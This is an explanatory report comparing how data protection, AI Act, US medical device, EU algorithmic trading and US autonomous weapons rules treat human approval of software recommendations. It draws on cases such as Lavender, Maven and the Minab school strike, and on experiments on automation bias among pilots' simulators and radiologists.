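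Rules on algorithmic trading can cover simple tools. ESMA's *Algorithmic trading* (2016) stated that even an algorithm with a few steps, such as one that copies prices from an exchange, could count as algorithmic trading. ESMA deleted that answer on 21 October 2026 without giving a reason, but neither the definition nor the February briefing exempts simple algorithms. Standard features of trading platforms can count too. The TRADE's *ESMA updates guidance on algorithmic trading* reports that orders placed through functions that manage them automatically qualify, and a firm that uses someone else's platform remains responsible for compliance.

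A firm with three traders might use a small program that suggests a price for each order. ESMA accepts that such a firm can test less than a high-speed trading company, but the firm still needs the limits, the monitoring and the yearly self-assessment. It might remove the program and have its traders type in every price. Its orders would then fall outside the definition, but they would depend entirely on manual entry, which is where the Citigroup error began.

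Requiring a click on each order also limits how much damage a faulty model can do in a day, as the loan clerk's separate approvals do, but ESMA's classification doesn't account for this. The benefit is lost if one click can release a whole batch, or a large order that software then splits into thousands of pieces. ESMA could reasonably treat a tool that fills in one small order at a time differently from tools that allow either of these. It already expects firms that trade by hand to guard against wrong prices and sizes, so it could keep those safeguards for such a tool and drop the yearly self-assessment without giving up much protection.

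## Human judgment over the use of force: military policy

The EU's markets regulator ignores a trader's confirming click if software has already set the terms of the order. US policy on autonomous weapons does nearly the reverse. A weapon can track a target and choose when to fire without counting as autonomous, as long as a person selected the target. The policy covers only weapons, so it doesn't seem to apply to software that draws up a list of targets for an officer to approve.

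### Three kinds of weapon system

The policy is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The department first issued it in 2012 and can rewrite it without Congress, because it is an internal policy rather than a statute.

Once activated, an *autonomous weapon system* can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An *operator-supervised* autonomous system does the same, but an operator can stop an attack before it causes unacceptable damage. That operator is on the loop, like the clerk who has one minute to object to a refusal. In a *semi-autonomous weapon system*, an operator selects the individual targets or specific groups of targets, and the system is intended to engage only those.

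If a commander sees five enemy tanks on a road and launches a drone at them, the drone is semi-autonomous even if it flies itself, recognises the tanks, selects which to hit first and times the strike. If the commander instead sends it to attack any tank of a certain model that it finds in a valley, it is autonomous, because the commander has chosen a type of target rather than a specific group. Financial rules treat timing differently, since a trader who leaves only the timing of an order to software is already trading algorithmically.

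The idea of a specific group can be hard to apply in the field. The Just Security article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may now hunt for them one by one. If they do, it is doubtful that the commander selected those targets in any useful sense, and it is unclear who would be accountable for an unlawful attack.

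Whether a weapon is autonomous can also depend on how an army uses it. Anduril markets its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, but according to Just Security, its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target. Under the directive, a system with an autonomous mode needs the same approval as any other autonomous weapon, even if its users normally keep that mode off.

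### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The directive requires designers to build both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define the phrase. According to Just Security, the US told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the setting.

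A commander may exercise this judgment well before an attack, by learning how a weapon behaves and then choosing where, when and against what to activate it. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each target. A defence official nonetheless told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. That may describe military practice, but it doesn't match the directive, which defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further operator input and explains how to get one approved. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 revision, told reporters that it did not prohibit any particular weapon system, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

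The other requirements are more concrete. The military must test a weapon in realistic conditions, against opponents who try to defeat it. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator for more input. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status and switch its functions on and off.

Most autonomous weapons must also pass a *senior review* before formal development and again before the military fields them. Three officials must approve each time: the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and either the under secretary for research (before development) or the under secretary for acquisition (before fielding). They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets,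 and has passed a legal review. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms or intended targets requires a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

| System | Who selects the target | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | The weapon | Required, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jamming |
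| Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | The weapon, while an operator can stop it | Required, except for certain defences against objects |
| Semi-autonomous weapon | An operator | Not required |
| Targeting software that is not part of a weapon | An operator, from the software's proposals | The directive does not apply |

The exception for defences covers weapons such as ship's guns that shoot down incoming missiles by themselves. An operator must supervise the weapon, and its targets must be objects rather than people. When the weapon defends a crewed ship or a staffed base, the attack must also be *time-critical* (too fast for people to handle) or a *saturation attack* (too many weapons at once for people to handle).

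The Defense Department relaxes its review of some weapons because a hurried operator can't act fast enough. Under US medical device law, time pressure is instead a reason to regulate, and the FDA regulates software for urgent decisions because clinicians don't have time to check its advice. The two positions are compatible because the crew of a ship under missile attack may die if they have to approve each shot, and a mistaken shot at an object in the air will usually do less harm than one at a person. Neither reason applies to software that proposes people or buildings as targets.

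### Why targeting software falls outside

The directive's exclusions include cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines and "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". Software that analyses surveillance data and proposes targets to an officer appears to belong in the last group. However, the directive doesn't mention such software and takes its definition of a weapon system from the department's dictionary, so a lawyer could argue that some of it is part of a weapon. But Congress seems to think the directive excludes such software, since a House committee proposed extending the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change".

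A semi-autonomous weapon, such as an armed drone, may include software that finds potential targets and brings them to its operator's attention. The rules on testing, training and controls apply to that software. Because of the exclusion, they don't apply to software that does the same thing on a computer in a headquarters, even though its proposals could lead to hundreds of strikes by many different weapons. The department's general principles for AI still apply there, including that staff must use "appropriate levels of judgment and care", but they don't require a senior review.

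### Lavender

Lavender, which the Israeli army used in Gaza, is the best-known example of targeting software whose proposals people may have barely checked. The magazine +972 reported in April 2024, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was male. The officers also said that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

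The army denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts must examine each target independently to verify that an attack would be lawful.

These accounts conflict more about what the software did than about how the army reviewed its output. An army can require independent examination while overworked officers spend only 20 seconds on it. The officers spoke anonymously, and the records that would show how long reviews took are not public. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites the reports as an example of overreliance, in which operators treated the software's recommendations as if they were human decisions.

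On either account, a person approved the strikes. If a US unit used the same software in the same way, the directive's exclusion would apply whether its officers spent 20 seconds or two hours on each target. Unlike data protection law, the directive has no test of how carefully a person examined a proposal, and for software that isn't part of a weapon, it doesn't require that careful examination be possible.

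### Maven in the Iran war

The main US targeting software is Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to Just Security, the military has used it since at least 2019, when it helped in the operation that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. In early tests it correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow. Those figures are probably a poor guide to the current version. In March 2026 the department made Maven a program of record, which gives it a settled place among the department's programs.

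During the war with Iran that began in February 2026, the US reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as it could have processed before Maven. The department's chief AI officer later said in a sworn declaration that xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to Maven workflows used to deploy more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. NOTUS adds that Anthropic's model Claude reportedly helped organise the first day's attacks. The commander of US forces in the region confirmed only that they were using "a variety of advanced AI tools".

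A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but the time available to review each one depends on how many teams worked in parallel. Working around the clock, 50 teams could have spent more than an hour on each target, while five teams would have had about seven minutes. The military hasn't published the number of reviewers or the time they took, so the pace is a reason for concern but doesn't prove rubber-stamping. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, called the US and Israeli pace of 17,000 targets in 40 days "near unprecedented in modern conflict", but Just Security cautions that nobody can definitively attribute that pace to AI.

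The department says that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of an AI tool. It has said little publicly about what an operator must check before approving a target.

### The Minab school

On 28 February a US Tomahawk missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school, a girls' school in Minab, Iran. According to NOTUS, the strike was a mistake, reportedly caused by outdated data that labelled the school as a military facility. Later reporting, which Just Security summarised in July, indicated that commanders had bypassed warnings about old intelligence. The department had not publicly completed its investigation at that point.

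Nobody has publicly established that an AI system proposed the school as a target, or that an officer relied on one when approving the strike. A separate Just Security article on protected sites also says the extent of AI's contribution is unclear. The strike took place during a campaign that used targeting software heavily, so a connection is plausible but unproven.

Even if Maven did propose the target, the outdated record reported as the cause could have misled a human planner too, though software can spread a bad record through many more proposals in a day. If commanders with the authority to stop the strike were warned and went ahead, someone had noticed the problem, so the failure was not automation bias in the usual sense. A rule that only required human approval would not have prevented it.

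Such questions may be impossible to settle afterwards. When asked about strikes in Iraq in 2024 that reportedly involved AI and killed civilians, the department said it could not determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. If the military doesn't record which proposals came from software, it can't measure how often its officers reject them or how often the approved ones are wrong.

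### The rewrite of the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered it to review the text every year after that. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 version is the only one available, though the department could have revised it without publishing the change.

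The department has meanwhile been reorganising its forces around autonomous weapons. A memo of 30 November sets a timetable for a new Autonomous Warfare Command. The department plans to send President Trump its choice for the first commander by 7 January, and the command is to reach initial operating capability by October 2027. The milestones reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) don't include the directive.

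The military also revised its targeting doctrine in April. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Chinese-language article from a Russian state news agency, relays Western press accounts of the document. People initiate actions under the current rules, but the doctrine reportedly describes a possible move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. Fully autonomous systems might be needed because of the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress, according to the document. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision resulted from a review lasting several years. If these accounts are right, the military treats human approval as its current practice but doesn't promise to keep it.

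AI companies have also tried to set their own limits on how their models are used. Anthropic refused to remove contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March, the department responded with what Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company. The weapons term follows the same boundary as the directive, since it covered weapons that act by themselves but not software that proposes targets to people.

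### What Congress may require

Both chambers of Congress have drafted rules on targeting software as part of the annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version covers autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting. Commanders and operators would have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility", meaning that they can supervise, intervene in or terminate a system's use of force, ensure that the force is lawful, and understand the context in which the system operates. The department would have to sort systems into two tiers by how much human judgment they need, record the data and logic behind target selection, train staff to question and override AI outputs, and collect reports of failures. Those records could help answer the open questions about Minab.

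The Senate text would also prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon and prohibit autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment. Just Security notes that an earlier bill let the secretary of defense waive the second prohibition and that the committee's text does not. But the main test is still whether human judgment is "appropriate", and a person who can only terminate an attack might satisfy part of the new definition without approving anything. None of the Senate proposals specifies how much time or information a reviewer needs.

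The House Armed Services Committee would instead tell the department to extend its directive to AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about the use of force. These include systems for planning operations, developing targets, choosing weapons and recommending attacks. The wording closely resembles the EU AI Act's test of material influence and would have a similar effect, since an officer's approval would no longer keep the software outside the policy. But the House text leaves most of the policy's content to the department, which could write demanding rules for targeting software or very lenient ones.

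According to Clark, the reason for the change is that people with different expertise check one another on a conventional planning staff, whereas it is almost impossible to find out how an AI system reached its plan. Bill Bender, a retired general and former Air Force chief information officer, also told Air & Space Forces Magazine that oversight is needed, but he worries that Congress might be slow to loosen restrictions as the software improves.

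Congress still has to combine the two texts, and it normally passes a compromise in December or January. In October, while the bill was unfinished, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to keep strong safeguards in it.

On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, and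 that targeting may move faster than people can verify it. More than 200 civil society groups and advocates had gone further in June. According to JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026), they called for an immediate halt to AI in "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, because a human in the loop could become a means of "rubber-stamping" killing. In November *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out what lawmakers should ask the department about AI in targeting and its protections for civilians.

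### Should targeting software count as a weapon?

*Defining Autonomy*, published in July by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS, a Washington think tank, proposes extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to software. The present definition depends on whether a system selects and engages targets, not on what it is made of. Bondar and Mande argue that officials nevertheless apply it to drones and missiles, even though software increasingly combines the sensor data, assigns the targets and determines when to strike. They would therefore define an autonomous weapon as any agent, "whether embodied in a munition or running as the software that commands ...", that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

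Bondar and Mande want the military to adopt such software faster, under government ownership and with systematic evaluation, because Ukraine and Russia are ahead. Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map made by volunteers and now coordinates drones, identifies friendly forces and analyses live video. Drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war, and Bondar and Mande conclude that the software connecting them is the real weapon system. But much of their case is a forecast. They expect the software to select and engage targets without an operator "soon", and they describe Maven as a tool for intelligence and targeting that can't yet direct thousands of drones.

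The proposal's scope is unclear. The definition still requires that no human intervene, so Lavender, whose targets a human approved in 20 seconds, would not be an autonomous weapon. But Bondar and Mande also write that the directive would cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill, which could include software that only proposes targets.

If the department adopted the broader reading and treated Maven as a weapon system, the directive's rules on realistic testing, understandable controls and operator training would then apply. As long as officers still selected every target, Maven would be semi-autonomous and exempt from the senior review. A version that launched attacks by itself would need the three officials' approval, unless one of the exceptions applied.

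Calling software a weapon could also make the category too broad to be useful. Just Security gives the example of an analyst who uses AI to sort satellite images and then verifies the results. This seems to add little risk compared with purely human work, yet the software could contribute to a strike months later. If every such tool counted as a weapon, the department would have to test thousands of programs and updates as weapons, and might test them all superficially.

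One argument for keeping the present definitions is that people already know them. They have spread from the directive into public debate, and the Just Security article argues that governments, companies and legislators need a shared vocabulary more than a new one. It proposes tightening the existing terms by explaining how closely bounded a group of targets must be and how to classify AI agents that plan and carry out several steps. It also concedes that in future autonomy may not lie mainly in the weapon, so it disagrees with Bondar and Mande less than its title suggests. Horowitz, who has also run experiments on automation bias with Lauren Kahn, told NOTUS that the 2023 text was written to adapt to new technology. He would rather Congress wrote the central role of people in decisions about force into law.

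A separate category for targeting software, as in the House bill, seems more practical than either position. It would let the department keep its three kinds of weapon and still require testing and records for software that recommends attacks. It would also avoid a dispute about whether a program on an office computer is a weapon, since the answer has little to do with how well an officer can check the program's proposals.

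### Talks between states

International negotiations have mostly followed the same boundary. Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on especially harmful weapons, agreed in 2013 to discuss lethal autonomous weapons. In 2016 they decided to form a group of government experts, which has met on the subject since. The UN later set 2026 as the target for a binding treaty that would prohibit fully autonomous weapons. By July the talks had not produced one, partly because governments still disagreed about how to define these weapons, according to Just Security.

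Software that only proposes targets has received attention more recently. The research institute SIPRI (2025) compared it with autonomous weapons and found that both affect people's role in targeting decisions, though they differ in the scope of their use. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), written for the UN's June 2026 exchanges on military AI in general, drew on research into autonomous weapons and into the automated tools that Israel has used in Gaza.

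Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has asked states for binding rules on autonomous weapons, including a ban on those that target people. A post on the ICRC blog, which is not a statement of its official position, raises similar concerns about decision-support software. The post accepts that this software differs from an autonomous weapon because it only proposes targets. But it argues that unpredictable systems challenge the law of armed conflict as a whole, and that people can't properly understand how an opaque system reached its recommendation. On that view, an officer who approves the recommendation may be unable to judge whether the target is lawful. Philosophical theories of meaningful human control require a similar understanding.

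The US and China discussed the subject in November, when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026) reports in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Even if both governments put Bessent's wording in writing, an officer who spent 20 seconds approving a target would comply with it.

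## The same design under five sets of rules

If a bank clerk takes 20 seconds to approve a loan refusal, the decision probably still counts as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR, whereas US weapons policy treats an officer who approves a target that quickly as having selected it. Some of this difference could come from the software, since one system assesses loans and the other identifies targets, so it helps to apply all five sets of rules to the same designs.

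Three designs occur in every field. With a *ranked list*, the software ranks several options and gives reasons for each, and a person picks one. A doctor might see four antibiotics with a guideline passage beside each, and an officer might see a dozen possible targets with the intelligence on each. With an *approve button*, the software proposes a single option, such as refusing a loan or buying 10,000 shares at a stated price, and nothing happens until a person accepts it. With an *objection window*, the software goes ahead unless someone stops it within a set time, such as a minute.

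The table covers a personal loan under data protection law and the AI Act, a drug for a stable patient under US device law, a share purchase under EU trading rules, and a strike under Directive 3000.09. The loan software is assumed to count as AI, and the drug software is assumed not to use scans or sensor readings.

| Rules | Ranked list | Approve button | Objection window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection (Article 22) | Outside, unless the clerk draws strongly on the ranking | Outside if the clerk genuinely reviews the case; covered if not | Covered, unless the clerk reviews the case in time (inference) |
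| EU AI Act | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk |
| US device law | Not a device if the doctor can check the reasons | A device, but the FDA doesn't enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the doctor can check the reasons | A device (inference) |
| EU trading rules | Outside if the trader then sets every term of the order | Algorithmic trading | Algorithmic trading |
| US weapons directive | Semi-autonomous if part of a weapon; otherwise outside | Semi-autonomous if part of a weapon; otherwise outside | Autonomous if the software controls the weapon |

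The results differ most for the approve button. A share order with an approve button always falls under the trading rules, a weapon with one never counts as autonomous, and under Article 22 the result depends on what the clerk does. The objection window gets the stricter result in every field, though this is an inference in two of them. Only the AI Act puts all three designs in the same class.

### The less certain results

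Article 22 doesn't mention decisions that take effect by default. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, a commentary on the UK rules, human involvement must be active and genuine, and a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect. A clerk who lets the minute run out could have influenced the decision but did nothing active. Another clerk might open the file, agree with the software and deliberately let the refusal go out. That involvement may well be genuine, but the record could look the same because neither clerk objected. A bank with an objection window would therefore struggle to prove that anyone had reviewed a case.

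In the UK, the result also depends on who uses the software. For police and other law enforcement bodies, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) treats a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so an officer's silence probably wouldn't count as meaningful involvement. The intelligence services have a looser test, under which an opportunity to object would probably be enough.

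Software that orders a drug unless a clinician objects within a minute would almost certainly be a device under the FDA's rules, because it does more than recommend. The FDA's guidance on decision support doesn't discuss this design, but the FDA excludes software from the definition of a device only if it isn't meant to "replace or direct" a professional's judgment. It also considers the level of automation when it assesses whether a clinician can check a recommendation.

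In trading, the ranked list is the uncertain case. According to ESMA, using a model that doesn't execute orders itself can count as algorithmic trading if the model influences how other algorithms set the terms of an order. A ranking of shares could therefore be covered if it feeds an execution program, but the same ranking on a trader's screen would not be, as long as the trader decides every term. National supervisors may not all have applied the definition this way. ESMA (2026) said that its briefing focused on areas where their practices had diverged.

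The weapons results depend on the meaning of "select". The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the text of Directive 3000.09, defines target selection as "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". The directive also lets a semi-autonomous weapon identify *potential* targets and bring them to an operator's attention, provided that the operator keeps control over the decision to select. So if software shows an officer one building and an approve button, the officer selects the target by clicking, although on a literal reading of the definition the software has already selected it. An objection window doesn't give the officer that decision, because a weapon that an operator can only override is still autonomous.

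### What the class depends on

| Rules | What the test looks at | Does an approving human change the class? | What happens about rubber-stamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection (Article 22) | The person's involvement in the decision | Yes, if the review is genuine | The decision counts as automated |
| EU AI Act | The output's influence on the decision, judged from the intended purpose | Generally no | The class stays the same; providers must address automation bias and deployers must assign competent reviewers, but only for high-risk systems |
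| US device law | The professional's chance to check the basis | Only if the software lets them check | The maker must make checking possible; the class stays the same if nobody checks |
| EU trading rules | Who or what sets the order's parameters | No | The class ignores the click; automatic limits apply whether or not the trader pays attention |
| US weapons directive | Who selects the target | Yes | For weapons, the military must train operators and provide clear displays; there is no test of how carefully they review each target |

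Only data protection law reclassifies a system's decisions when reviewers stop checking them. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which accompanies the UK regulator's draft guidance, refers to evidence that organisations implement this standard of meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

In the weapons row, "yes" means only that approval changes the class, not that the directive requires approval. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) complains that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders often cite a human-in-the-loop requirement that doesn't exist.

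The word "influence" has nearly opposite effects in two of the rows. Under the AI Act, a system on the high-risk list can escape that class only if it doesn't materially influence a decision. The FDA says the software it leaves unregulated may "enhance, inform and/or influence" a health care decision. A ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat can strongly influence a doctor and still not be a device, if the doctor can see where the ranking comes from.

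### Do speed, harm and training explain the differences?

The US and the EU regulate the same medical software differently. Software that lists antibiotics with guideline passages is probably not a device in the US, but it is one in the EU, in class IIa or higher. The doctor's training, the urgency of the decision and the harm from a wrong drug are the same in both places, so none of these factors alone can determine how the software is classified, though they might still explain some differences between fields.

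Speed explains why the US device rule doesn't exempt software for urgent decisions. It probably also explains why trading firms need automatic limits, since nobody could approve orders as fast as a computer can send them, but not why a trader's click doesn't change how the trading is classified. ESMA's list of covered activities includes decisions to rebalance a portfolio under preset rules, which a fund might make once a quarter. A trader could study the proposed order for a week before clicking, and it would still be algorithmic trading. In weapons policy, urgency can even relax the rules, because some defences against fast attacks are exempt from senior review.

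The amount of harm at stake doesn't explain the differences. Software that recommends strikes from a headquarters computer appears to fall outside the weapons directive, while software that recommends refusing a 5,000-euro personal loan is high-risk under the AI Act. The amount of money at stake doesn't explain the AI Act's boundaries either. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the entry on credit doesn't cover software that assesses only companies, or companies and the owners backing their loans. Such software could refuse a manufacturer a loan of 5 million euros without being high-risk.

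The kind of harm is a better explanation, at least for finance. ESMA traces the risks of algorithmic trading to order terms that could endanger the market. An order at a badly wrong price can do this whether or not a trader approved it, and much of the damage falls on people who have never dealt with the firm. A bad loan decision or prescription mainly harms one person, whose file a reviewer can open. It seems reasonable to give a reviewer's check more weight in those cases, although this is an inference about the rules and not a reason their drafters gave. A careful trader could also catch a wrong price, so the argument supports automatic limits better than ignoring every check. The explanation also doesn't fit weapons policy. A mistaken strike kills particular people, and an officer could examine the intelligence on them, but the system's class doesn't depend on whether the officer does.

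A reviewer's professional training matters most in US device law, where software that gives the same recommendation can be exempt if it is for a nurse but not if it is for a patient. Training has little effect on how the other rules classify systems. Judges are highly trained, but the AI Act's high-risk list still includes software intended to assist them. The weapons directive requires the military to certify that operators of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons have been trained to exercise judgment over the use of force, but this training doesn't change a weapon's class.

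### Lobbying and politics

The best evidence of outside pressure concerns the approve button in US medicine. Until January 2026, software had to offer several options to qualify for the exclusion. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, critics said this forced developers to build "artificial choice" into tools even where clinical guidelines pointed to one best course. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) adds that many people thought the FDA had gone further than Congress intended. The agency then stopped enforcing its rules against some software that gives a single recommendation.

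Lobbying may have contributed to this change, but other explanations are plausible. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) links the new guidance to the Trump administration's emphasis on deregulation and innovation, so the FDA might have relaxed its policy without much pressure from companies. The critics also had a good point, because adding three inferior drugs to a list doesn't make the best one safer. As Covington notes, the FDA kept its interpretation of the statute and changed only its enforcement. The requirement that a doctor can check the basis for a recommendation comes from Congress, and neither the criticism nor the new guidance removed it.

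Trading firms would presumably also like human approval to exempt them, but ESMA expected some to argue that it does and rejected the argument. An industry's influence therefore doesn't reliably predict whether approval changes a system's classification. Lobbying could still have shaped the laws as legislators drafted them, but the changes in US medicine aren't evidence that it did so in other fields. Lobbying seems to explain how leniently an agency applies a test better than it explains why the test depends on whether a person has a chance to check in one field and on how order terms are set in another.

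### Purpose and timing

A more convincing explanation, though still an inference, is that lawmakers and officials in each field started from a different problem. Article 22 developed from rules against judging people by automated profiles, so human involvement is central to it. Congress was separating medical products from information that doctors could assess for themselves. The trading rules are meant to keep markets orderly. The weapons directive dates from 2012 and dealt mainly with weapons that find their own targets. The US military began using Maven to help find targets for people to approve some years later.

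The directive's definition has barely changed since then. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) found that the revision kept the 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon and only removed the word "human" before "operator", which made no practical difference because the directive defines an operator as a person. Officials could have used the revision to cover software that proposes targets, but they kept a boundary based on who selects the targets.

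Timing helps explain why the rules treat rubber-stamping differently. The AI Act, US device law and the weapons directive all classify a system before anyone uses it, when nobody can observe how carefully users will check its output. A data protection authority usually examines decisions an organisation has already made, so it can ask what the clerk did. Timing isn't the whole explanation, because Colorado's new law also applies to actual decisions, yet it covers a score that affected the outcome even if a clerk reviewed it carefully.

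These tests also give designers different ways to change a system's class, some of which do little to improve safety. Under the FDA's earlier policy, a developer could add weaker options to a single recommendation. A trading firm can have its traders retype a model's suggested price and quantity, although ESMA might object if they copied every suggestion. A military contractor could move software that proposes targets from a drone to a headquarters computer, where the directive's testing rules probably wouldn't apply. A bank has fewer options under the AI Act, because changing what the clerk does doesn't change the class. It would have to stop the software from evaluating applicants, which is the main reason to buy it.

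## What studies of automation bias found

Lawmakers who relax the rules when a person approves an AI's recommendations assume that people will reject at least some of the bad ones. Psychologists have tested this since the 1990s, first with simulated flights and more recently with doctors who consult AI chatbots. People in these experiments often follow wrong advice, but they also ignore a lot of correct advice. How often they do either varies greatly with the task and the person.

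### Two kinds of error and four proposed causes

An *error of commission* is following wrong advice. For example, a clerk might approve a refusal even though the payslips in the file show that the applicant can easily repay. An *error of omission* is missing a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when neither the software nor the clerk notices that a payslip is forged. Requiring approval gives the clerk a chance to catch a wrong refusal. It helps less with the forged payslip, because the clerk sees no warning on the screen.

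Researchers have proposed four main causes. The simplest is that people save effort. If checking a file takes five minutes and the software is wrong in one case in 50, a clerk spends more than four hours on checks for each error they could find.

People also learn to trust a system that is usually right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more of these errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Reviewers may therefore become worse at catching errors as software makes fewer of them.

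Divided attention is another cause, since a reviewer with several tasks looks less closely at each. In laboratory experiments, some people skipped the cross-check, some saw the contradicting information but discounted it, and others looked at it without taking it in.

The last proposed cause is that clerks fear taking the blame alone if they override the software and turn out to be wrong. If they agree with it, they can point to the software. The evidence for this seems to come more from what staff tell researchers than from experiments.

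### Simulated flights

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the classic experiment. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment more fully. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and several gauges. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. They knew that the gauges and map were always right but that the aid could be wrong.

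The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed the aid an average of 3.92 times. Nearly a quarter followed it all six times.

On average, the students guessed that the aid was about 81 percent reliable, when it was 94 percent. Knowing that it made mistakes was evidently not enough to make them check it. Students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds, though this correlation can't show which came first.

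Over all 100 events, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89, and students without it to about 84. The aid caused new errors but still improved the total. According to the paper's abstract, students without the aid did better, which is true of the events the aid missed but not of the total. The students had nothing at stake, and a professional might check more carefully.

### Radiologists

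*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who read 50 mammograms and used the standard scale to rate how suspicious each one looked. A supposed AI system suggested a rating every time. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
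|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The figures probably overstate the effect in hospitals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice rather than how they work with a real product. Every reading also came with a suggestion, so the table doesn't show how many of the misleading cases the radiologists would have rated correctly without one.

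In a smaller study published in July 2026, ten readers examined 60 cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The tool had failed to mark the cancer in 14 cases. Readers' median detection rate for those cancers was 71 percent unaided and 39 percent with the tool. Eye-tracking cameras showed that readers looked at these images slightly less often and for slightly less time when using the tool.

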